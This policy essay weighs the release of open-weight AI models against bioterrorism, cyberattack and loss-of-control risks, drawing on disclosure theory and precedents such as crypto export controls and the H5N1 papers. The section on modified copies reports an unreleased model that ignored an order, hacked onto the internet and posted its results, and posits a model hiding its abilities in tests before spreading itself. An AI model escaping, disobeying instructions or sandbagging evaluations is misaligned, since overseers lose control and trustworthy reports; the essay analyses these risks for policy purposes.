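In biology, capable models may help attackers more than defenders, because attackers may be able to act much faster. Supporters of access often say that such models help defenders at least as much, which may be true of software, where a company can send a correction to millions of machines overnight. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the argument about biology in a post on the company's website in July 2026. He fears that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines.

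Even some strong supporters of wide access make an exception for biological threats. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points out in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants safety to come from a "balance of power" among many users of advanced AI but leaves biological threats out of that plan. Wroe concludes that the plan cannot be very reliable against cyberattacks either. That doesn't quite follow, because defence could work against cyberattacks even if it fails against biological threats.

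AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in 2025, just after Anthropic had said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. He estimates that if open-weight models reached that level, they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards did.

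"In expectation" means an average over possible futures. In most years the models would probably cause no pandemic, but they might, with a small probability, cause one that killed millions. Greenblatt puts Covid's death toll at about 30 million and thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Since 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, his total requires either a chance nearer 0.3% or the inclusion of pandemics worse than Covid. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter objected that terrorists already ignore many cheap ways to do enormous damage. Greenblatt answered that a few attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this low.

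Valuing each death at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large. Yet he does not conclude that people should campaign against release. He puts the chance that AI systems seize control from humans at roughly 30%, and he thinks open models probably reduce this danger enough to outweigh the deaths. Open models let outside researchers study how to make AI safe, and they show the public what AI can do. He won't campaign for release either, because release would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

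His view would probably change once models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. The leading closed models may be approaching the first threshold. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, although writing code is only part of research.

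The benefit to safety research is the weakest part of Greenblatt's calculation. Another commenter found little evidence that safety researchers had used the largest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek rather than much smaller ones. If small models are enough, society could have most of the research without publishing anything that helps a terrorist. Greenblatt says that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access, which supervised inspection could partly provide. He also thinks that strict checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. His figure of 100,000 deaths is for releasing such models without those checks in place.

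### The most optimistic developer

Suppose several developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability. Each wants what is best for the world and judges independently whether publication would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefit and others underestimate it. One release is enough to make the ability public, so the developer with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this produces too many harmful releases even if nobody is greedy or careless.

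If *p* is the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful release for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the paper's example, the true value of the action is −1, and each estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a harmful release is then about 16% with one developer, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

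Unlike the developers in the model, real developers read many of the same test results, so their errors are not independent, and ten companies may amount to three or four separate judgements. The model also leaves out the money developers make from releases, which pushes them towards publishing.

A conscientious developer can allow for the curse by setting a higher threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for a case where the action is as likely to be good as bad. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate of the action's value above zero, but one of four people facing the same choice should act only on an estimate above 1. The group could also vote or defer to a law, but a national law only recreates the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

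People who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's Curse* concedes that following its principle might not have improved history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that strong pressure to conform used to hold most dissenters back. A good average record among leakers and inventors is also poor evidence about an act that might start a pandemic, because the potential harm is much greater.

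The curse also has a reverse form, which supporters of restriction mention less often. When any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic party decides, and too few good things happen. A licensing scheme that let each of several agencies veto a release would have this fault. The argument is therefore better support for deciding jointly than for always deciding against release.

### Modified copies and loss of control

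Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the aims people intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Even if a developer succeeded, anyone with the weights could retrain the model to behave differently, and the developer could not switch off the retrained copy. Once a model is capable enough to resist its users or spread by itself, publishing it therefore risks somebody turning a copy into a system no one controls. Lessig fears that somebody will deploy a system with instructions to protect itself from anyone who tries to disable it.

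The best-known escapes so far have involved closed models. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI without their usual guardrails. According to Transformer, a day before reporting that attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an order to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Keeping weights private does not ensure control, but OpenAI was able to pull the model back, which would have been impossible if its weights had been published.

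The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), agrees that nobody can keep an open model permanently aligned, but he thinks this adds little to the danger of a takeover. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If their developers have not learned to align them, those models are the more urgent danger. Otherwise, the developers have six months to prepare for dangerous open models and would have stronger AI to help them afterwards.

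This reassurance fails if nobody notices the danger during those six months. In a scenario from a commenter on Greenblatt's essay, a model hides its abilities during the developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and copies begin to spread on their own. But a model that can deceive its developer is also dangerous inside the company. Fear of losing control is a strong reason to supervise what developers do in private with their most capable models. On Alexander's reasoning, it is a weaker reason to keep less capable models from the public.

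### Anthropic's position and its interests

Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter in support of open weights, and people often describe it as wanting to ban them. In his post, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated such a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposes forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models. People planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would not stop them. He asks for three other measures:

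- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The measures on chips and distillation mainly address Amodei's greatest worry, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. He favors testing to address misuse, and thinks it would have to be global, including China. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

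Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters and try again, but the developer of an open one could not rely on filters because users can run the model without them. The same test would therefore probably stop more open models than closed ones. That may be justified if open models are more dangerous, but it helps explain why critics interpret the proposal as a ban. Alexander calls Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, more bluntly accuses the company of wanting to outlaw whatever makes such models worth having.

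The critics' main charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* attributes the charge to Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (2026) argues that Anthropic's real motive is control of the technology, and that testing and distillation rules could significantly restrict open models without a formal ban.

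Anthropic has a lot to gain from restriction, since it has never released an open model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The blog post *Cui Bono* adds that chip controls and action against distillation protect the money that companies like Anthropic spend on training.

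Some of Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the charge of self-interest well. It opposed a ban that would have hindered its Chinese rivals in the American market. In Massachusetts it backed a version of a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue developers, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. But Anthropic can afford tests that a small competitor cannot, so its support for strict rules could still be self-interested. Amodei's motives don't affect whether his claims about biology are true. They matter more in deciding who sets the thresholds and runs the tests, and no developer, including Anthropic, should do either.

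### Waiting for a warning

Someone who accepts several of these arguments still has to decide when to act. Alexander thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he advises people worried about AI not to fight them now. He argues that governments would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover meets that condition, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

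Alexander argues that misuse of open models would provoke a government ban before it caused a catastrophe. If criminals use the models to hack companies, he expects the damage to run to billions of dollars and the government to ban the models long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism scares him more, but he argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He thinks AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be a campaign of anthrax letters that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything.

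Alexander concedes that progress may be too fast to allow a warning. Bioterrorism is rare, so there might be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts come at random, about once a year, and the interval lasts six months, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will also make attempts more frequent. With four a year, the chance falls to about 14%, which is still high when the next attack could kill millions. He also replies that hacking alone will alarm people enough.

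Even these figures are generous, because investigators would have to notice that AI had helped. Deaths also might not rise gradually. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more people. But a contagious virus may infect almost nobody or spread around the world, so the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, while the institutions needed to deal with it take years to build.

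Alexander's plan also faces the problem that releases are irreversible. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded. The plan is safe only if none of those models can do much worse than the attack that triggered the ban. For hacking, this risk may be tolerable, since defenders can keep repairing their systems. For biology, somebody would have to test what each model can do before its release, as Amodei wants, rather than wait for a first attack.

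## Weighing defence against misuse with a simple model

Publishing a capable model helps some people attack and others defend, so the effect on safety depends on which group gains more. Scholars studied this problem well before the debate over model weights, because people who find a flaw in ordinary software have to decide whether to tell the public.

### When disclosure helps security

The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts two slogans. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system gets safer when outsiders can examine it. Soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's explanation, which is that disclosure has separate effects on attackers and defenders. Each can be small or large, which gives four cases.

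| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: the design of an encryption method |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: how thieves got into one bank, which other banks want to know |

A capable AI model usually belongs in the "information sharing" corner, where the obvious policy is to tell only the defenders, as trusted access attempts to do. But Swire thinks public disclosure does more good when there are many defenders, no way to reach only the friendly ones and no chain of command to make them act. Hospitals and small water companies fit these conditions fairly well.

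Swire also explains why secrecy protects a military base better than a program. A soldier who walks into a hidden trap may get only one try, whereas a hacker can probe the same firewall repeatedly and learn from each failure. This weakens the case for hiding how a chatbot's safeguards work, because anyone with an account can probe them. The argument applies less to keeping the model's weights secret, because sending questions to a service does not reveal them, although distillation can copy some of the model's abilities.

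*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that the scheme rates each effect as high or low but gives no numbers. In a comment on the blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks the two effects into parts and applies them to AI research. Attackers gain little from a publication if they already have the knowledge, could work it out themselves, or lack the skill or equipment to use it. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A new idea mainly helps experts who nearly had it already, while published model weights help people who could never have afforded to train the model. A foreign intelligence agency with its own AI researchers may gain almost nothing from a release that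 makes a small gang much more capable, so a release isn't shown to be safe just because the most capable attackers already have the technology.

Defenders benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can act on it, which means someone must find a fix and get it to everyone at risk. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key that opens one door. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys. A burglar could use the discovery immediately, but owners would have had to change their locks building by building.

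Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication is less good for security in AI than in software, and that it does net harm in a significant fraction of cases. AI can imitate people, so it often exploits habits that no software update can fix, such as recognising one another by voice. They mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This reasoning dates from 2020, when the debate was mostly about fake text and voices. It applies less well to models that break into computers, where the remedy is often an ordinary patch.

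### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let *B* be the expected yearly loss from some kind of attack if nobody releases the model. If somebody does release it, new attackers add an expected loss of *X*. Defenders also use the model, and they prevent a share *d* of all losses, old and new, that they would not otherwise have prevented. The yearly loss after release is (1 − *d*)(*B* + *X*), which is lower than *B* when

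*d* > *X* / (*B* + *X*).

| Invented case | *B* | *X* | Share *d* that defenders must prevent | Yearly loss if *d* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common attacks, such as break-ins to steal data | $1,000m | $100m | More than about 9% | Falls from $1,000m to $880m |
| A rare catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic | $10m | $1,000m | More than about 99% | Rises from $10m to $808m |

In the first case, attackers do a lot of damage without the model. If defenders become slightly better at stopping all attackers, they prevent more damage than the new attackers cause. In the second case, there is hardly any existing damage to prevent, so defenders have to stop nearly all the damage that the release causes.

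This is why somebody can consistently favour publishing a model that finds security holes and oppose publishing one that helps design viruses. The value of *d* is likely to differ too. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, whereas there is still no vaccine against HIV. Amodei's argument that biology favours attackers amounts to saying that *X* is large and *d* is small in that field.

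But the subject alone doesn't settle the question. Hackers who could shut down a national power grid belong in the second row, although they work with software. And defenders may not achieve a high *d* even against common attacks. Zhang doubts that openness still favours defenders, partly because AI tools are too unreliable to trust in the systems that attackers most want to enter.

The formula also compares release only with doing nothing. Suppose that in the first case trusted access would let defenders prevent 10% of losses without admitting any new attackers. Yearly losses would fall to $900m. For release to do better, defenders would need to prevent more than about 18% of post-release losses, twice the original threshold.

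In practice, analysts estimate something like *B* first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with the risk from attackers who don't use language models, based on past frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much risk the models add. Analysts have plenty of records for common crimes but no past rate for AI systems escaping human control.

### What the formula leaves out

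The formula covers only losses from attacks. If defenders in the first case prevented just 5% of losses, releasing the model would raise yearly losses by $45m. Release would still be worthwhile if people gained more than $45m a year in extra value from translation, research and other uses. Shevlane and Dafoe note the same limit in their own framework, which they offer as one input to a decision about publishing.

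An average also hides how bad the worst outcome is. An expected loss of $1,000m a year could mean losing that sum every year, or it could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion. A society can budget for the steady loss, but it may never recover from the catastrophe. The small probability is very hard to estimate, and a government could not use historical records to determine whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If it were 1 in 100,000, *X* would be $10m and the threshold would drop from 99% to 50%.

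The model also leaves out power. A lost dollar counts the same whoever loses it. The formula assumes that everyone agrees who the attackers are, but a government that uses AI to catch dissidents will call itself a defender. Neither *B* nor *X* includes Howard's fear that a few companies will become stronger than any state, because a company can gain that kind of power without attacking anyone.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

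NTIA counts a risk as marginal, or added by a release, only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed weights, greater with this kind of model than with other technology, and greater than what earlier open models have already made possible. The test is meant to be fair, since it makes little sense to ban one tool while an equally dangerous alternative stays legal. NTIA adds that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

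The comparison can produce very different results for different kinds of misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automatically finding software flaws, because free tools such as fuzzers already did the same job. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images. Making these with Photoshop took skill, but people without that skill could make them once somebody had fine-tuned an open model on a particular person. The judgement about software assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not analysed the marginal risk completely.

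The result depends on the baseline, which is the situation the release is compared with. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that raises risk by no more than 5% over the last one. After ten releases that each raise it by 5%, risk is about 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although every developer obeyed the rule. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can get a large increase past such a test by splitting it into smaller steps. Small increases from several developers at once also add up. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by about 10%.

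The scheme that Tse and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because it bases precautions on how far an open model is ahead of or behind the best closed ones. A model ahead of them would get the most intensive testing, while one well behind would get a simplified evaluation. If the best closed models improve quickly, a model that once needed the most intensive testing will soon qualify for the simplified evaluation, though it is as dangerous as before. Tse and colleagues do warn that comparing models on release day is not enough to determine how much harm will follow, since people can still modify the model.

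Companies apply similar reasoning to their own models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI could do so only if the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

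Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish this. It would have to know how capable the rival's model was and how well its safeguards worked, and rivals have reasons to conceal both. Even a correct comparison could mislead, because some attackers may not know about the rival's model and others may do more damage by combining the two. A second model also adds its own risk of escaping control. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

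One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. Measuring from a fixed point shows the accumulated risk, but attributes all of it to the latest developer. In the example above, an eleventh release would raise the risk from 63% to 71% above the starting level. Forbidding it would prevent only that last increase, so the developer could fairly complain that it was being punished for ten releases it had no part in.

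That complaint has limits, as an example from Williams and colleagues shows. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to give him cancer. Each owner can say that the man would have fallen ill without exposure in their mine, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers who expect somebody else to publish if they don't should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

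Both baselines are useful, for different decisions. Comparison with existing models shows what a government would achieve by blocking one release, which may be very little. Comparison with a fixed point shows whether total risk has become intolerable, in which case the government may have to act on all developers together or pay for better defences. The second comparison needs a fixed limit, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting before anybody calculates marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that older industries have such limits. In British nuclear power, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, regardless of the risk at other plants. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which are harder to connect to a number of deaths.

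### The value of delay

So far the example has treated the fix as immediate. Suppose that, for common attacks, defenders need six months with the model before they can prevent 20% of losses. If the developer publishes at once, losses run at $1,100m a year for six months and then at $880m, so the first year costs $990m. If defenders get the model six months before the public does, the first year costs $940m. But if the developer waits six months and gives nobody early access, the first year costs $1,050m, which is worse than immediate publication because the delay postpones the repairs as well as the attacks.

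Some evidence from software suggests that early warning matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers disclosed in full with those disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of their potential targets.

A delay removes the dangerous period entirely only if defenders finish their fixes before it ends. If the work takes eighteen months and the delay lasts six, a year of exposure remains. If preparation takes five years, as it might for a pandemic, a six-month delay removes only a tenth of the exposure. Even that reduction may be worth having when millions of lives are at stake.

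The developer does not fully control the length of the delay either, since it ends when anybody publishes an equally capable model. NTIA therefore recommends that the government track how long open models take to match closed ones. Defenders could treat a new ability in a closed model as a warning and start work then. Waiting for proof of harm would use up part of the delay, but acting early may entrench measures that do not work, a tension that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

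Some devices never receive security fixes. Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured internet-connected devices, first appeared in 2016, and copycat versions followed the release of its source code. According to SecurityWeek, new variants were still appearing in June 2019. If nobody updates a device, delaying a release by even several years protects the device only until the release.

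## What earlier dangerous technologies show

Governments and companies have tried to restrict public access to encryption software, information about software flaws, engine controls, virus research and the design of the hydrogen bomb, but people got access in each case. The harm ranged from very little to more than half a million tons of air pollution, and it depended a good deal on what the authorities could still control afterwards.

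### Strong cryptography

Cryptography turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies. American law classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

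As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that he needed one for the program, for the mathematical paper that described it, and for his instructions in English. Later rules exempted code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the President, who had no time limit, and no court could review the outcome. Two of three Ninth Circuit judges held in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas and that this licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing,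 so the ruling never became binding precedent.

By then the controls were failing anyway. In 1991 the computer scientist Philip Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting files and email, and copies soon spread abroad. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the dispute, describes the controls of the early 1990s as increasingly ineffective. Foreign companies sold encryption too, and online shops needed it to protect credit card numbers. According to the Cato Institute's *Four Pillars Down, Thousands to Go*, the Clinton administration announced in 1999 that companies could export strong encryption to commercial users in most countries after a one-time review.

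The government had also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping its own means of access. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes the Clipper Chip, which the White House proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every key. The chip's algorithm was secret, but the government let a panel of outside experts examine it, and they found no significant risk that a shortcut could break it. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the separate mechanism that let the police listen. The panel's review of the algorithm had not revealed this flaw. Supervised inspection of an AI model could fail in the same way if the developer decides which parts the inspectors examine.

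The export rules did their most lasting damage to security. To sell browsers abroad, American companies had shipped versions with deliberately short keys, and many servers went on accepting these "export-grade" keys long after the law changed. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2015 scan of the web which found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could alter the browser's request so that the server used a short key, without the browser detecting the change. Breaking the key required a long calculation, but much of it could be done in advance and reused for many sites. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break into a connection in about a minute. Browser makers responded by refusing short keys, about fifteen years after the government had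 stopped requiring them for export.

Some of the harm officials feared did happen. Criminals use encrypted phones, and ransomware uses strong encryption to lock victims out of their files. But investigators could still carry out surveillance. The US courts' wiretap report for 2013 counted 2,100 wiretaps authorised by state judges. Investigators met encryption in 41 of them and failed to get past it in nine. They may not have requested wiretaps they expected to fail, and encrypted messaging has since become much more common, so these numbers understate the problem today.

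The government controlled the telephone network instead of encryption. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build systems that police could tap, but it did not require them to break encryption that customers had added themselves. Police also learned to hack phones directly.

### Software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as read other people's files. Software companies used to prefer that nobody talk about vulnerabilities, and researchers who reported them privately often got no answer. In the 1990s, many researchers therefore started to publish the full details on mailing lists. This embarrassed companies into acting, but attackers learned about each vulnerability on the same day as everyone else.

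Most of the software industry now uses a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, sets a deadline for a fix, and publishes when the fix is ready or the time runs out. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, set its deadline at 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has allowed 90 days since it started in 2014.

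The threat of publication seems to speed up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) found that at any given moment a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. Google's Project Zero reported in 2022 that over three years it had sent software makers 376 flaws under its publication deadline, and that they had fixed 93% of them. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Few companies want Google to publish their mistakes, though, so an unknown researcher may have to wait longer.

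Disclosing software flaws harms people who are slow to install patches. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured attacks before and after disclosure and found that releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw set off a burst of attacks, which gradually subsided. Attackers probably used the patch to find the flaw.

Secrecy can also cause harm. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and kept it secret for its own use. Somebody obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and posted it online in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but in May a worm called WannaCry used the tool to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. According to Britain's National Audit Office, the worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, even though the patch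 had been available for two months.

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

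The usual form of coordinated disclosure does not suit this discovery, because no single company can patch the flaws. Repairing them means replacing the encryption in browsers, banks, phones and other devices worldwide. Withholding the methods in the meantime is reasonable, but the companies have set no date for publishing them, and evidence from software suggests that makers fix flaws faster when they face a deadline. The announcement alone may create some of that pressure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the NSA has called the discoveries a "significant threat", and that Apple, Google and other large companies have called for a faster move to the new standards.

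Disclosing weaknesses in encryption to the US government is also awkward, because the NSA helps to protect American networks but breaks into foreign ones. Adrian and colleagues argued that leaked documents about the agency's attacks on private networks were consistent with its having broken a widely used form of encryption without telling anyone. A foreign bank may therefore not be reassured that the American government knows the details of a weakness. According to a New York Times story cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies reply that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have a point, since two developers found weaknesses within months and a third may soon do the same.

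Outside cryptographers cannot check the discovery because they have not seen it. They have to rely on Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed and which has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anybody can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys, but the AES result needs expert review. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green adds that there could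 not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the internet is already changing its algorithms and the new ones need testing.

AI may also make the usual deadlines too long. A finder who gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw assumes that nobody else will find it in that time. This was often a reasonable assumption when finding flaws took rare skill, but it becomes less so as models make them easier to find. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

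### Repair rights and diesel engines

Manufacturers glue devices shut, limit the supply of spare parts and withhold diagnostic software. They argue that customers and independent mechanics would otherwise hurt themselves or expose devices to hackers. In *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress, the American consumer protection agency, the FTC, found "scant evidence" for their justifications. According to Grist's *Should customers be able to repair their devices?*, the manufacturers' evidence of injuries amounted to one battery incident from 2011. The FTC also had no empirical evidence that independent repair shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' data. It relied mainly on public comments and submitted research, so it could have missed some injuries, but the manufacturers had every reason to submit any evidence they had.

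Removing a diesel truck's emission controls harms many people besides the owner because it pollutes the air they breathe. In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the records of companies that sold parts and software for this purpose to estimate how many trucks had been altered. It estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 pickup trucks in about a decade, or 15% of those originally sold with them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides, about one ton each. This has the same effect on air quality as adding nine million properly equipped trucks to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck. The EPA assumed that each product sold was used to alter one truck. It counted only sales it had investigated and did not try to estimate the national total.

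The Cato Institute uses the EPA's estimate to argue against laws that would force manufacturers to open up their software. It writes that the pollution has already entered the atmosphere, although the EPA's figure covers emissions over the trucks' whole lives. It also cites a 2019 survey in which a third of 770 equipment dealers said they had serviced illegally modified machines. That share could be large even if few owners tamper, because it includes dealers who had seen only one such machine.

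The more serious problem with Cato's argument is that all this tampering happened while manufacturers were restricting repair. Owners did not need the manufacturer's software, because they could buy a ready-made kit. The restrictions may even have added to pollution. EPA (2026) reports that many farmers chose older machines without modern emission controls because they could repair those machines themselves, though it gives no numbers.

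By late 2020 the EPA had settled more than 70 cases against sellers of devices that defeat emission controls, involving over a million devices. Owners may repair their own engines. Mondaq's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) explains that they may even take an engine out of its certified configuration to do so, as long as the engine is back in that configuration before the vehicle returns to service. Under guidance from July 2026, manufacturers must also give owners the emissions repair information they give their own service centres, according to Truck News' *EPA expands right to repair access for vehicle owners*.

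This arrangement works only if someone enforces it. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop criminal charges for tampering. In July the EPA proposed to abolish a safeguard that cuts an engine's power when the truck runs out of the fluid that cleans its exhaust. Environmental groups object in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles on the road then ran without the fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths by 2055. The 2% is an assumption, not a forecast, but a small share of users can do enough damage to make a safeguard fail badly.

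### Pathogen research

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because the animals catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another.

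Both teams submitted papers to leading journals. In December the US government's advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the methods would get them privately, an arrangement that would now be called trusted access. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and officials in the countries where the viruses of most concern were circulating would have had to apply. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that no such system could be ready soon, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

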